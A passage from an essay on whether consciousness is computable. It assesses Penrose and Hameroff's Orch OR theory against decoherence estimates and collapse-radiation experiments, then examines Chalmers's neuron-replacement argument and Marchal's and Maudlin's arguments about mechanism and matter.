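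Nobody has tested this formula directly. In 2003, Penrose and three colleagues proposed putting a tiny mirror into a superposition and watching for its collapse. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues calculate in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021) that a mirror of 10⁻¹² kilograms should collapse in 2 to 13 thousandths of a second. They also list the experiments that had come closest. Some kept rubidium atoms in superpositions half a metre wide, but a single atom is far too light for this test. Others put vibrations of about 10¹⁶ carbon atoms into a superposition, which involved enough mass to be relevant but lasted only about 10⁻¹² seconds. According to Curceanu and colleagues, a direct test still needs better laboratory techniques.

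Hameroff and Penrose have suggested that conscious moments might occur every 25 milliseconds, which would match brain rhythms of 40 cycles per second. Dividing ħ by 0.025 seconds gives an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. A molecule at body temperature has roughly a trillion times as much thermal energy. E can be this small because it only sets the rate of collapse, but the superposition has to survive the molecules' thermal motion for 25 milliseconds.

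### Microtubules and orchestration

When Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind*, he had no candidate for where in the brain this could happen. Hameroff wrote to him to suggest microtubules, hollow tubes 24 nanometres across that form part of the internal scaffolding of cells. Their walls consist of 13 columns of the protein tubulin. Cells throughout the body contain microtubules, but Hameroff and Penrose think those in neurons have a special role, partly because they help control the strength of connections between neurons.

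Their theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Each tubulin can switch between shapes, and in Orch OR it can also be in a superposition of them. According to *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, the shape depends on an electron inside a water-repelling pocket of the protein. Anaesthetic gases act in pockets of this kind in various brain proteins, which is one reason Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, took an interest in them. In the theory, many tubulins join in one large superposition, which processes information until gravity makes it collapse. The collapse leaves each tubulin in a definite shape, and the resulting pattern influences when and how neurons fire.

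"Orchestrated" refers to the organisation that distinguishes these collapses from others in nature. In the interview behind Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), Penrose said that there is an element of "proto-consciousness" even when a speck of dust collapses into one of two places. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) quotes Hameroff and Penrose's further requirement that, for a conscious thought, the superposition be "adequately organized, imbued with cognitive information, and capable of integration and computation". It must also stay isolated from its random surroundings until it reaches the threshold for collapse. Penrose adds that it must extend over large areas of the brain, because an occasional non-computable event in one place would be of little use.

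The value of E determines how many tubulins are needed. Hagan and colleagues give 10⁹ tubulins for a collapse after 500 milliseconds. A collapse after 25 milliseconds needs twenty times as much energy, and so about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. If a tenth of the tubulin in each neuron takes part, as they assume, that means about 20,000 neurons.

These figures depend on how one describes the movement of mass when a tubulin changes shape. Hameroff and Penrose considered treating each half of the protein as a smooth ball that shifts by a tenth of its radius, as a collection of separate atomic nuclei, or as a collection of separate protons and neutrons. They chose the nuclei, which give the largest E and the fastest collapse, and assumed that each nucleus moves only by about its own width, a few femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). Much of the later dispute is about whether this choice is legitimate.

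### Where the non-computable step enters

The formula gives only the average time before a collapse, not which alternative survives. In standard quantum mechanics the outcome is random, with probabilities given by the amplitudes. Penrose conjectures that in the brain "some subtle non-computational decision" replaces chance. Connections between neurons would respond to these decisions, so the brain's output could be non-computable too.

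A program could emulate the brain even if everything in Orch OR were true except its claim that the outcomes of collapse are non-computable. Suppose gravity does collapse superpositions in microtubules and these collapses are conscious moments, but their outcomes are random. A program could then calculate the amplitudes and use a random number to choose an outcome with the right probability, which is enough to count as emulation. So evidence for quantum effects in the brain, or even for gravitational collapse, would not be evidence that the brain does anything non-computable.

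To make the outcome of collapse non-computable, Penrose needs a law that determines it, or at least influences it, in a way that no program can reproduce. He has not published one. In 2012 he described the necessary theory as "presently unknown in detail" and wrote that it was hard to imagine how physics could incorporate the sort of capacity his Gödelian argument demands. Curceanu and colleagues report that he has not supplied any dynamics for collapse, computable or not. Diósi published an equation that produces collapse at the expected rate, but the collapse is random, with probabilities that a program can calculate.

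Penrose has suggested that collapse might result from chaotic behaviour in some future version of quantum mechanics, but chaos alone does not make a process non-computable. He has also been unsure what kind of law to look for. He told Nautilus that the choices look random at this stage, and that he had once thought the universe might be deterministic but not computable. He then said that whatever people use for conscious understanding must lie "a lot deeper" than that, on a borderline between determinism and complete freedom. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical review by physicists, pointed out that Orch OR has to appeal to a new theory of nature that "may" allow non-computable effects, which is still true.

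### Would a superposition last long enough?

Most of the early criticism was about decoherence, the process by which a system's surroundings destroy its superpositions. Tegmark gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. When a water molecule bounces off the grain, the molecule's path depends on where the grain is, so it carries away a record of the grain's position. One collision is enough to end any observable interference between the two positions. In Orch OR, gravity has to collapse the superposition before decoherence destroys it. Penrose accepts that in most of nature the random effects of decoherence would swamp those of his new theory.

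Tegmark calculated how quickly decoherence would occur in the brain. For a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell, and collisions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he used an existing model in which a kink, a boundary between two regions of opposite electrical polarisation, travels along the tube. The kink carries about a thousand times the charge of an electron. If it were in two places separated by more than the tube's diameter, the electric force of the nearest ion would end the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A kink needs about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross even a short microtubule, and thoughts take between a hundredth of a second and a second. He concluded that the parts of the brain involved in thinking behave classically, because superpositions there would end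 at least ten orders of magnitude faster than thoughts occur.

Hagan and colleagues agreed about the neurons, whose firing is never in superposition in Orch OR. But they objected that the microtubule calculation assumed a travelling kink in superposition, with a separation of 24 nanometres. In Orch OR, the superposition is instead between two shapes of tubulin, whose nuclei are only a few femtometres apart. They also replaced the kink's net charge with the much weaker influence of tubulin's uneven charge distribution, and accounted for how the surrounding water weakens electric forces. With these changes, the superposition lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

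That is still too short, so they added a form of shielding. Inside cells, a protein called actin can form a gel around bundles of microtubules. They proposed that the gel orders the water near the tubes and keeps stray ions hundreds of nanometres away, which would extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. The gel would then turn to liquid, allowing the microtubules to communicate with the rest of the cell. Tegmark had also argued that a quantum system would decohere as soon as it exchanged information with neurons. Their answer is that, in Orch OR, the microtubules are isolated at one time and communicate at another.

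They also criticized Tegmark's formula because it implies that superpositions don't last as long at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters see. This is a reasonable objection to the formula as a general law, but it does not show that his figure is badly wrong at body temperature, the only temperature that matters here.

The reply shows that Tegmark's 10⁻¹³ seconds does not apply to Orch OR as Penrose and Hameroff describe it, but not that the superpositions last long enough. Its most favourable range, 10 to 100 milliseconds, includes the 25 milliseconds that Orch OR needs but falls short of 500. That range also depends on shielding that the authors proposed but did not measure. And the calculation is for a bundle of microtubules, whereas Orch OR requires a joint superposition of about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in thousands of separate cells. Generally, the more particles a superposition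 involves, the more ways its surroundings can disturb it.

In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, but they denied that Tegmark had ruled out every quantum account of the brain. They suggested that decoherence itself might play the role that Orch OR gives to gravity. Penrose conceded in 2012 that the coherence his theory needs is "enormously far beyond" what standard calculations predict for simplified models of cells, but he argued that real cells are highly sophisticated and might have evolved structures with unusual quantum properties.

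The dispute is only about whether quantum effects could last in the brain. Orch OR fails if Tegmark is right. Even if Hagan and colleagues are right that the brain might contain long-lived superpositions, this would not show that gravity collapses them, that the collapses are conscious or that their outcomes are non-computable.

### The search for collapse radiation

Physicists have also tested gravitational collapse without using brains. In Diósi's equation, collapse gives every particle a series of small random kicks, even when the particle is not in a superposition of distant places. A charged particle emits radiation when kicked. The amount depends on a length called R₀, the width over which the theory spreads out a particle's mass. The theory has to spread the mass out because E would be infinite for a mass concentrated at a point, and every superposition would collapse instantly. A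 smaller R₀ means harder kicks and more radiation, with half the R₀ giving eight times as much.

Diósi leaves R₀ for experiments to determine. Penrose proposed that a particle's mass is as spread out as its quantum state, which fixes R₀. For the nuclei in a cold germanium crystal, this gives an R₀ of about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. Combining Penrose's proposal with Diósi's equation leaves no adjustable number, so the combined theory is easy to test.

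Donadi and colleagues looked for the radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in Italy that blocks all but about a millionth of the cosmic rays. They used a germanium detector 8 centimetres across, surrounded by copper and lead, and spent about 62 days recording photons with energies between 1,000 and 3,800 kiloelectronvolts. At these energies the 32 protons in a germanium nucleus radiate together, which makes the predicted signal 32 times stronger than if each radiated on its own.

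The detector recorded 576 events, while a simulation of ordinary radioactivity predicted 506. The simulation was imperfect, and the researchers did not treat the 70 extra events as a sign of collapse. With Penrose's value of R₀, their formula predicts about 140,000 events. R₀ must be larger than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value, to be consistent with the data at 95% probability.

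Two later searches set stricter limits. The table gives the limits from all three searches as reported by Curceanu and colleagues, who converted them to a common definition of R₀.

| Search | Data | Photon energies (keV) | Smallest R₀ allowed (metres, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | germanium detector, about 62 days | 1,000–3,800 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 | germanium, 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 | about 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
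| XENONnT, 2026 | liquid xenon, 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

XENONnT is a dark-matter detector, and its data contained no significant excess either. Its limit is about ninety times Penrose's value for germanium.

Donadi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation" was ruled out. Five years later Curceanu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2021 experiment, argued that people had read too much into the result. The experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's equation and Penrose's rule for R₀. It did not test the formula τ ≈ ħ/E by itself, because that formula predicts no radiation. Diósi's equation is also not ruled out if R₀ is larger than the XENONnT limit, or if the equation is modified so that the kicks contain fewer high frequencies.

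The narrower reading is correct, but it only partly defends Penrose. Donadi and colleagues assumed that collapse happens at random moments, like radioactive decay, and they note that Penrose made the same assumption in a 2019 paper with two colleagues. Curceanu and colleagues also insist that anyone who changes the equation to escape the limits must specify the change, so that other experiments can test it. Until Penrose provides an equation, these experiments can't rule out his version of collapse, but only because it makes no prediction about their results.

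All three searches test whether gravity causes collapse, but not whether collapse is non-computable. They assume that collapse is random, whereas Penrose conjectures that a non-computable process replaces this randomness in the brain. Finding the radiation would have supported a theory whose probabilities a program can calculate.

### What the limits mean for Orch OR

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues applied the Gran Sasso result to Orch OR and judged the theory highly implausible if collapse follows the simplest gravitational model. The figure of 10⁹ tubulins treats each nucleus as a compact lump a few femtometres wide, but the Gran Sasso limit requires Diósi's equation to spread the mass of a nucleus over a region thousands of times wider. Shifting mass that spread out by a few femtometres hardly changes its distribution, so E is almost zero and collapse takes far longer.

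Compact nuclei would be a problem for Diósi's equation even without the radiation searches. Donadi and colleagues calculate that with an R₀ of 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the kicks would warm a simple gas by about a ten-thousandth of a degree a second, or nearly nine degrees a day, unless another effect carried the heat away. Penrose's own rule seems to create a similar difficulty for Orch OR, whatever equation governs collapse, because the length it gives for germanium, 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, is already about a thousand times the width of a nucleus.

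Hameroff and Penrose could return to the version in which each half of a tubulin is a smooth ball. The radiation limits have little effect on this version, because the ball is much wider than R₀. But E is far smaller in it. If the ball's radius is 2 nanometres, the formula Hagan and colleagues give for this case implies that a collapse in 25 milliseconds needs about 10¹⁵ tubulins, instead of 2 × 10¹⁰. On their assumption about how much tubulin takes part, that means about a billion neurons.

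The larger movement also speeds up decoherence. The ball shifts by about 0.2 nanometres, roughly a hundred thousand times further than the nuclei in the original version. In Hagan and colleagues' formula, the time before decoherence shrinks by the same factor, so even their most favourable estimate falls from a tenth of a second to about a microsecond. These calculations are rough, but they show that the two main objections to Orch OR are connected, because the tiny displacements that protected it from Tegmark's argument require compact nuclei.

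### Experiments on microtubules and anaesthetics

Supporters of Orch OR put more weight on experiments with microtubules themselves. In 2007, *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* found essentially no experimental evidence that microtubules process information of any kind. In 2012, preliminary results from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan encouraged Penrose, who took them to show quantum-coherent effects in microtubules at body temperature. Nautilus reports that the 2013 announcement of vibrations in microtubules renewed debate. Ordinary objects vibrate too, so a vibration counts as a quantum effect only if classical physics cannot explain it.

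In 2024 Babcock and colleagues reported superradiance in large networks of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and is a component of tubulin. In superradiance, many molecules share the energy of absorbed light and release it together, faster than any of them would alone. The result weakens the claim that biological structures are too warm and wet for quantum effects. But molecules that share a packet of light are not in a superposition of different arrangements of mass lasting for 25 milliseconds. The result therefore does not support gravitational collapse, and it does not show that superradiance has a function in thinking.

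Also in 2024, Khan and colleagues tested whether microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. They gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then exposed them to the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. The treated rats took longer to lose the reflex to right themselves when turned on their backs, and losing this reflex is a common sign that an animal has lost consciousness. Orch OR predicts this kind of result because, according to the theory, anaesthetics work by disturbing processes in microtubules.

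Of these experiments, this one bears most closely on consciousness, but many theories without quantum physics are also consistent with its result. Microtubules give neurons their structure and carry materials along them, so a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons respond to isoflurane through ordinary chemistry. To favour Orch OR over these explanations, an experiment would have to show that the drug protects a quantum state and that this protection keeps the rats conscious for longer.

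In 2025, Michael Wiest, one of the researchers on the rat study, defended a quantum theory of consciousness based on microtubules. He cited evidence that anaesthetics act on microtubules and that quantum effects occur in them, and argued that a shared quantum state could explain how separate brain processes form one experience. Even if he is right, the shared state could obey the Schrödinger equation and collapse at random, in which case a program could emulate it.

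## The view that a program could replace the brain, and Marchal's argument against basic matter

Position A is the view that the right computation produces consciousness. Even if a program could emulate the brain, supporters of this view would need a further argument to show that the program is conscious. The best-known argument uses a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain with computer chips, one neuron at a time.

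### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that a system's experiences depend only on its functional organisation, whatever its parts are made of. To describe this organisation, one lists the parts, the states each can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks a neuron-level description of a brain is probably detailed enough.

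Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon copy of his brain with the same organisation, which he calls Robot, experiences nothing. Surgeons could turn him into Robot one neuron at a time. They first replace a neuron with a chip that responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron would have, and add tiny converters that translate between the chip's digital signals and the chemistry of the surrounding cells. They then replace a neighbouring neuron, connect the two chips directly, and carry on until only chips remain. His behaviour never changes, because every chip sends the signals that its neuron would have sent.

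If Robot experiences nothing, experience must disappear somewhere along the series. It might vanish all at once, so that a single neuron made the difference between rich experience and none. Chalmers considers this very implausible, since no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. Otherwise, experience must fade gradually. He imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and is watching a basketball game. Joe says and believes that the uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing, but he experiences only pale pink and a slight twinge. Joe is rational and has no malfunction, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds that hard to believe, so he concludes that Robot is probably conscious.

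He uses another thought experiment, called dancing qualia, to argue that Robot's experiences would also be the same as his own. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) Suppose a chip circuit produced an experience of blue where the neurons it replaces produce red. Surgeons could install it beside those neurons, with a switch between the two. Each time someone flipped the switch, a tomato would change colour for the patient. But both circuits do the same job, so the patient would never remark on the change.

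Chalmers presents these as arguments about what is plausible, and he grants that the idea of Joe contains no contradiction. One weakness is that Joe's words come from the same organisation as Robot's, so someone who disregards Robot's claim to see red has no obvious reason to trust Joe's. Chalmers answers that there may be nobody in Robot to be mistaken, whereas Joe is a conscious person who misjudges his own experience. That makes Joe the stranger case, but nobody has met a person whose brain is half silicon, so the reliability of ordinary people's judgements about their own experience is weak evidence about him.

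Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance!* that the dancing argument equivocates. One possible equivocation is between a change in experience and an experience of change. To notice that the tomato has turned blue, the patient has to compare it with a memory of red, so the patient wouldn't notice a switch that didn't affect the result of this comparison.

Chalmers's principle does not mention programs, and it would apply equally to a copy whose parts were oracles. Getting from the principle to position A also requires assuming that a program can reproduce what each neuron does, which Penrose denies. If a neuron's firing depends on a non-computable process in its microtubules, a chip running a program will sooner or later fire when the neuron would not have. Joe would then no longer have the same organisation as the original person, and the argument could not continue. Replacing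 each tubulin instead of each neuron would not help, because no program can reproduce a non-computable step, at any level of detail.

Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could hold even if the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to realise the organisation that consciousness requires. It would then be true but would never apply to a chip. So the replacement argument works against position B, the view that a perfect simulation would lack consciousness, but gives someone who holds C very little reason to change their mind.

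### Marchal's hypothesis

Bruno Marchal, a researcher in Brussels, supposes that a program could replace the brain and asks what else would then have to be true. *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal, 2004) combines three assumptions.

- There is some level of description at which a doctor could replace your brain with a digital device without your noticing any change. This is the substitution level. It might be the level of neurons, of atoms or of something finer.
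- The Church–Turing thesis is true. In Marchal's version, all universal digital machines can emulate one another if one ignores speed.
- Statements of arithmetic are true or false independently of people and of the physical universe. Marchal calls this arithmetical realism. It covers statements such as Goldbach's conjecture or "this program halts".

The first two make up what most people mean by mechanism. Marchal builds in the third because his later steps need it.

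Marchal's mechanism puts few limits on what the brain is. He uses "brain" to mean whatever a program would have to copy to preserve you, and he allows that this might be the whole Milky Way. The brain could also be a quantum computer, since a Turing machine can emulate one. He also argues that nobody can know their own substitution level, so saying yes to the doctor is an act of faith.

Marchal does not defend mechanism. In *The Amoeba's Secret* (Marchal, 2023), an autobiographical account of his work, he keeps his own opinion private and says a convinced materialist can read his result as a reason to reject mechanism. He adds that this would be awkward for most materialists, because they are also mechanists.

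### Teleportation and duplication

The 2004 argument has eight steps. The first six are about a traveller whom machines scan and rebuild, always at or below the substitution level.

1. A machine in Brussels scans the traveller, destroys the original and sends the description to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds the traveller from local material. If mechanism is true, the traveller survives.
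2. The machine in Helsinki waits a year before rebuilding. An outside observer's notes mention the delay, but the diary that the traveller carries does not. Marchal calls the observer's notes the third-person view and the diary the first-person view.
3. Machines rebuild the traveller in both Washington and Moscow. The observer can predict everything that will happen. But each diary will name only one city, so the traveller cannot predict what "my diary" will say. Marchal gives each city a probability of one half.
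4. The machine in one of the two cities waits before rebuilding. The diaries cannot register the delay, so the probabilities stay the same.
5. The scanner leaves the original alive in Brussels, and a copy appears in Amsterdam. This is a duplication with no delay in Brussels, so a person about to enter the scanner should again give each city one half.
6. The rebuilding takes place inside a computer simulation of the city. If the simulation is detailed enough, the diary records nothing unusual for as long as it lasts, and the probabilities again stay the same.

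The duplication in step 3 is the surprising one because it produces uncertainty without any random event. Suppose every copy of the traveller keeps a diary and repeats the trip. After ten duplications, 672 of the 1,024 diaries record between four and six arrivals in Moscow, so to most of the diarists the results will look like tosses of a fair coin. Marchal offers this in reply to the objection that the traveller has nothing to be uncertain about, since both arrivals are certain.

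This reply counts every diary equally. That seems natural with 1,024 of them, but it becomes a serious problem when there are infinitely many.

### A program that runs all programs

The seventh step introduces a program that Marchal calls the universal dovetailer. It runs every possible program on every possible input. It cannot finish one program before starting the next, because some programs never halt, and no program can weed all of those out in advance. So it runs a little of each in turn. If each entry on a numbered list is a program together with its input, the work can go like this:

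- Round 1: step 1 of program 1.
- Round 2: step 2 of program 1, then step 1 of program 2.
- Round 3: step 3 of program 1, step 2 of program 2, then step 1 of program 3.
- Round 4: step 4 of program 1, step 3 of program 2, step 2 of program 3, then step 1 of program 4.

After 100 rounds the dovetailer has carried out 5,050 steps. It is extremely slow, but it eventually reaches every step of every program. Step 1,000 of program 50, for example, runs in round 1,049.

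Suppose that the physical universe is large and long-lived enough for a computer to run the dovetailer forever. If mechanism is true, infinitely many programs on the list emulate your brain in its present state, since there are endless ways to write such a program and endless environments to put around the brain. By the earlier steps, you cannot tell that you are in a simulation or how long the computer took to reach your state. You are like the traveller leaving Brussels, but with infinitely many destinations instead of two.

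Marchal gives the example of dropping a pen, which you expect to fall. If he is right, this expectation is correct only if the pen falls in most continuations of your present state, under some suitable weighting. A law of physics would be a regularity in those continuations, and the hardware running the dovetailer would not affect it. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, calls the barrier between us and that hardware a "Turing curtain", because we could never find out what the hardware is.

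An obvious objection is that the universe may be too small, or may not last long enough, to run more than a trivial part of the dovetailer. Marchal calls this ad hoc but grants that it is logically possible at this stage, so he needs an eighth step to rule it out.

### The movie-graph argument

Step 8 is about whether consciousness depends on a computer's physical activity. Marchal first published the argument in 1988. Standish describes it as follows.

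Engineers build an artificial brain on a glass plate from small devices that signal to one another with light. The brain runs a computation that, according to mechanism, is conscious. A camera films the run. The engineers then cut some of the connections and project the film back onto the plate, so that each device receives the light it would have received from its neighbours. All the devices go through the same states as before. If consciousness depends only on this activity, the brain is still conscious.

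The engineers keep cutting until the devices no longer affect one another. The plate now contributes nothing, so they remove it and switch off the projector lamp that lit it. Only a strip of film moving through a machine remains. But motion is relative, so a film moving past a still observer is equivalent to a still film with an observer moving past it. Someone who ties consciousness to physical activity would therefore have to say that the film is conscious whenever somebody walks past it.

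A materialist can object to the argument well before this point. When the first connection is cut, the states stay the same but their causes change, because the light now comes from a projector instead of a neighbouring device. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the parts affecting one another can say that it fades as more connections are cut. The dispute then turns to how the parts would have responded to different signals, because this claim depends on that as well as on the signals they received.

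### Maudlin's machine

Maudlin independently found a related argument and addressed this issue directly in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), which argues that three claims cannot all be true.

- Any machine that runs a certain program on a certain input has a certain experience while it does so.
- No machine has that experience unless it is carrying out a non-trivial computation.
- What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period. Adding an object that does nothing and touches nothing cannot make a difference.

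To show the conflict, he looks for the machine that could run the program with the least activity. He starts with an ordinary machine called Klara, whose tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for the other. Someone records the order in which Klara visits the troughs during the conscious run, then rearranges them so that Klara would visit them from left to right. If Klara returns to a trough, a pipe connects it to a second trough further along, so that both always have the same water level.

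A simple arm can now do Klara's work. It travels along the row, filling some troughs with a hose and emptying others by knocking out their plugs, exactly as Klara did. It would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. This is not a serious computation, so by the second claim the arm is not conscious.

Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and, for every step, a copy of Klara that a block holds in the state she had reached at that step. If a trough has the wrong water level, its float pulls out the block, which sets that copy of Klara running, and the arm stops. He calls the whole assembly Olympia. She responds correctly to every possible input, so she is running the program and, by the first claim, is conscious.

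On the original input, however, no float moves. The copies of Klara stand motionless, and their gears need not even touch. The only activity is the arm moving along the row, as it did when it was alone. Connecting the idle machinery has turned an unconscious system into a conscious one without changing its activity, which contradicts the third claim.

Maudlin says that he has no idea how neurons produce pain and that, for all he knows, suitably arranged water troughs could have toothaches, so his argument does not rely on the intuition that troughs cannot feel pain. He concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can work. Marchal sees the same conflict but keeps mechanism and gives up the idea that consciousness depends on physical activity.

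### Do idle parts matter?

The simplest reply is to give up Maudlin's third claim. Maloney (1999) argued in *Re: Implementation* that the entire physical structure matters, including inactive parts, because removing them changes the program. Marchal asked him how an inactive block could be necessary for an experience during a single run. Maudlin makes a similar point with a pinball machine. Moving a bumper that the ball never reaches changes what would have happened to a different ball, but doesn't affect this ball's path.

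Maloney's reply is still reasonable for a mechanist. Whether something is a computation depends partly on how it would have responded to other inputs, and the first two claims already make consciousness depend on computation. If so, it is not surprising that idle parts make a difference. But a mechanist who gives this reply must also accept that two brains could go through identical events for an hour and only one be conscious, because of machinery that neither brain used.

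Another reply, from Colin Klein, is that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine. Her oracle is a computable, stored record of an earlier run, which the arm follows instead of working out the answers. According to Standish, Klein thinks this is not the sort of computation on which consciousness might depend. A mechanist who agrees has to add to the original hypothesis a condition about how a machine carries out its program.

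In *MGA 3*, a post on the Everything List, an online discussion group, Marchal (2008) says his argument does not need Maudlin's machine. But he uses the machine against people who say the film lacks consciousness merely because it could not have responded to different inputs. Maudlin's method would supply the missing responses by adding idle machinery.

Meeker, in *Re: Maudlin's argument*, pointed out that Maudlin assumes a classical world, whereas in a quantum world the alternatives always occur with some probability. Standish adds that if the many-worlds view is correct, the blocked copies of Klara do run in some branches, so they are not inert and Maudlin's contradiction disappears. But he thinks this only moves the problem to the seventh step, which would apply because the multiverse would contain every possible human experience and so amount to a universe large enough for the dovetailer.

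Telmo Menezes read *Movie Graph Argument Revisted*, Standish's web page about the paper, and doubted that many worlds are equivalent to the relevant part of the dovetailer. Standish answered that every solution of the Schrödinger equation occurs. But on the usual many-worlds view, the universe follows a single solution from one starting state, and its branches need not include every computation. Even if they did, the physical amplitudes might make some experiences more common than the dovetailer would, and the underlying physics would then affect what people observe.

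### What would follow about matter

If the eighth step succeeds, experiences are associated with computations as mathematical objects, not with the activity of particular machines. Marchal then no longer needs a computer to run the dovetailer, because a true statement of arithmetic describes each step of each program, and by arithmetical realism these statements are true whether or not anything physical exists. The size of the universe therefore no longer matters to the argument. Basic matter, meaning matter that nothing else explains, could still exist, but it would explain nothing about what anyone experiences.

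Physics would then have to follow from arithmetic, as a theory of what observers inside all these computations should expect to see. Marchal believes that atoms and pens exist and denies only that they are fundamental. He also distinguishes the laws of physics from what he calls geography. The Moon's existence is geography, because observers in other histories need not find a Moon.

Although Marchal is a mechanist, he also concludes that no program can fully emulate the matter that people observe. A person's substitution level is the level of detail that matters to their mind. Infinitely many computations produce the same person but differ in everything below that level, and what the person finds on looking closely depends on all of them together. Calculating the odds of what they will find requires knowing which programs ever reach the person's present state. No program can determine this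 in general, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem.

Standish gives a weaker reason, which is that first-person uncertainty makes the observed environment random. But randomness is enough only if the probabilities are also non-computable, and nobody can prove this until someone defines them.

If Marchal is right, mechanism about minds conflicts with the popular idea that the universe is a computer. Suppose that one program generated the entire universe, including every brain. Brains would then be Turing-emulable, and mechanism would presumably be true. But according to Marchal, mechanism implies that observed matter is not fully emulable, so the universe would not be the output of a single program after all. An exception would be if the "brain" that a program has to copy were the universe itself.

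Marchal and Penrose can therefore both say that physics contains something no program can compute. Penrose thinks it occurs in the brain and contributes to thinking, whereas Marchal thinks it appears only below the substitution level, where by definition it makes no difference to anyone's mind.

### Does arithmetic run anything?

Many people would accept that "program 12 halts after 40 steps" is true without accepting that program 12 has ever run. They could accept arithmetical realism and still deny that arithmetic contains any experiences. Peter Jones, another member of the Everything List, objected that a computation is conscious only if basic matter supports it. In *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, a thread that Rudnyi started in 2017, Marchal compared this objection to invoking God. He also replied that a computation is a logical relation between states, and that any textbook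 on the theory of computation shows that arithmetic contains all such relations.

The textbook result is not in doubt, but it shows only which computations arithmetic can express, not that the truth of certain statements about numbers is enough for a conscious experience such as a toothache. David Nyman, who defended Marchal in the same thread, said that demanding a physical computer begs the question, because the dispute is about whether the physical world is fundamental. But assuming that computations in arithmetic are conscious without one also begs the question. The movie-graph argument is supposed to settle this, so anyone who rejects it on the grounds above can also reject the move to arithmetic.

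Nyman argued more convincingly that if a computation is only certain relations between physical objects, a materialist might as well identify consciousness with those relations and leave computation out. The materialist would then have no particular reason to expect a brain made of chips to be conscious, since its physical relations are different. A materialist who wants to say yes to the doctor has to explain both why the computation matters in its own right and why it needs matter.

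### The missing probabilities

The dovetailer runs every program, so in some continuation of the present moment a pen turns into a bird. A theory on which every experience occurs therefore seems compatible with any observation.

Marchal answers that the theory is about how likely experiences are, given one's present state. The many-worlds view of quantum mechanics also implies that very strange things happen somewhere, but a many-worlds physicist can calculate probabilities from the amplitudes. Marchal has no comparable rule. One cannot just count the continuations that contain a falling pen and those that contain a bird, because there are infinitely many of each. He says that the weighing should apply to complete, infinite histories, and that it is hard even to define when two computations count as the same history.

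Standish proposes giving a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The weight of a history would then be the total weight of all the programs that eventually run it. This might favour orderly worlds, since a program for a world where all pens fall could be shorter than one that makes an exception for a particular pen.

The proposal has to apply only to conscious programs, and nobody knows which programs are conscious. Standish maintains that the result does not depend on the choice of universal machine, but his formula measures program length on one chosen machine. Changing the machine can generally multiply such weights by a constant factor, which might be large enough to reverse which of two histories is more likely. He also does not derive any known law of physics from the rule. So the complaint that the theory predicts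 everything is fair for now, unless Marchal can get predictions without a full set of probabilities.

### Marchal's logical test

He tries to do this by asking only which logical rules hold for statements that have a probability of one. He looks for the answer in what a machine can prove about itself, so he uses Gödel's theorems in support of mechanism.

Marchal considers a machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, reasons correctly and never proves anything false about itself. Bp means "the machine proves p". Marchal defines p as certain when the machine proves p and does not prove the negation of p. Bp alone is not enough, because it can be read as saying only that p holds in every continuation of the machine's present state. If there are no continuations, every statement meets that condition, including contradictory ones. The machine cannot prove that a continuation exists, because by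 the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that it is consistent.

The added clause is always true of a correct machine. But the machine cannot prove this about itself, so the two definitions obey different logical rules in the machine's own proofs. Marchal also tries a version that requires p to be true as well, and another that requires this but drops the consistency clause. In each version he restricts the basic statements to those of the form "there is a number n with a certain checkable property", such as "program 12 halts after n steps". These correspond to the states the dovetailer reaches.

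All the resulting logics contain a rule that can be read as "if p is true, then it is certain that p is possible", where p is one of the basic statements. This is interesting because Robert Goldblatt showed in 1974 how to translate a simple form of quantum logic into a logic of necessity and possibility in which this rule is an axiom.

Quantum logic describes how statements about quantum measurements combine. If an electron's spin is certain to be "up" when measured vertically, a horizontal measurement would still give "left" or "right", so "up, and either left or right" counts as true. But no quantum state makes both "up" and "left" certain, or both "up" and "right", so "either up and left, or up and right" counts as false. In ordinary logic, unlike quantum logic, these two statements are equivalent.

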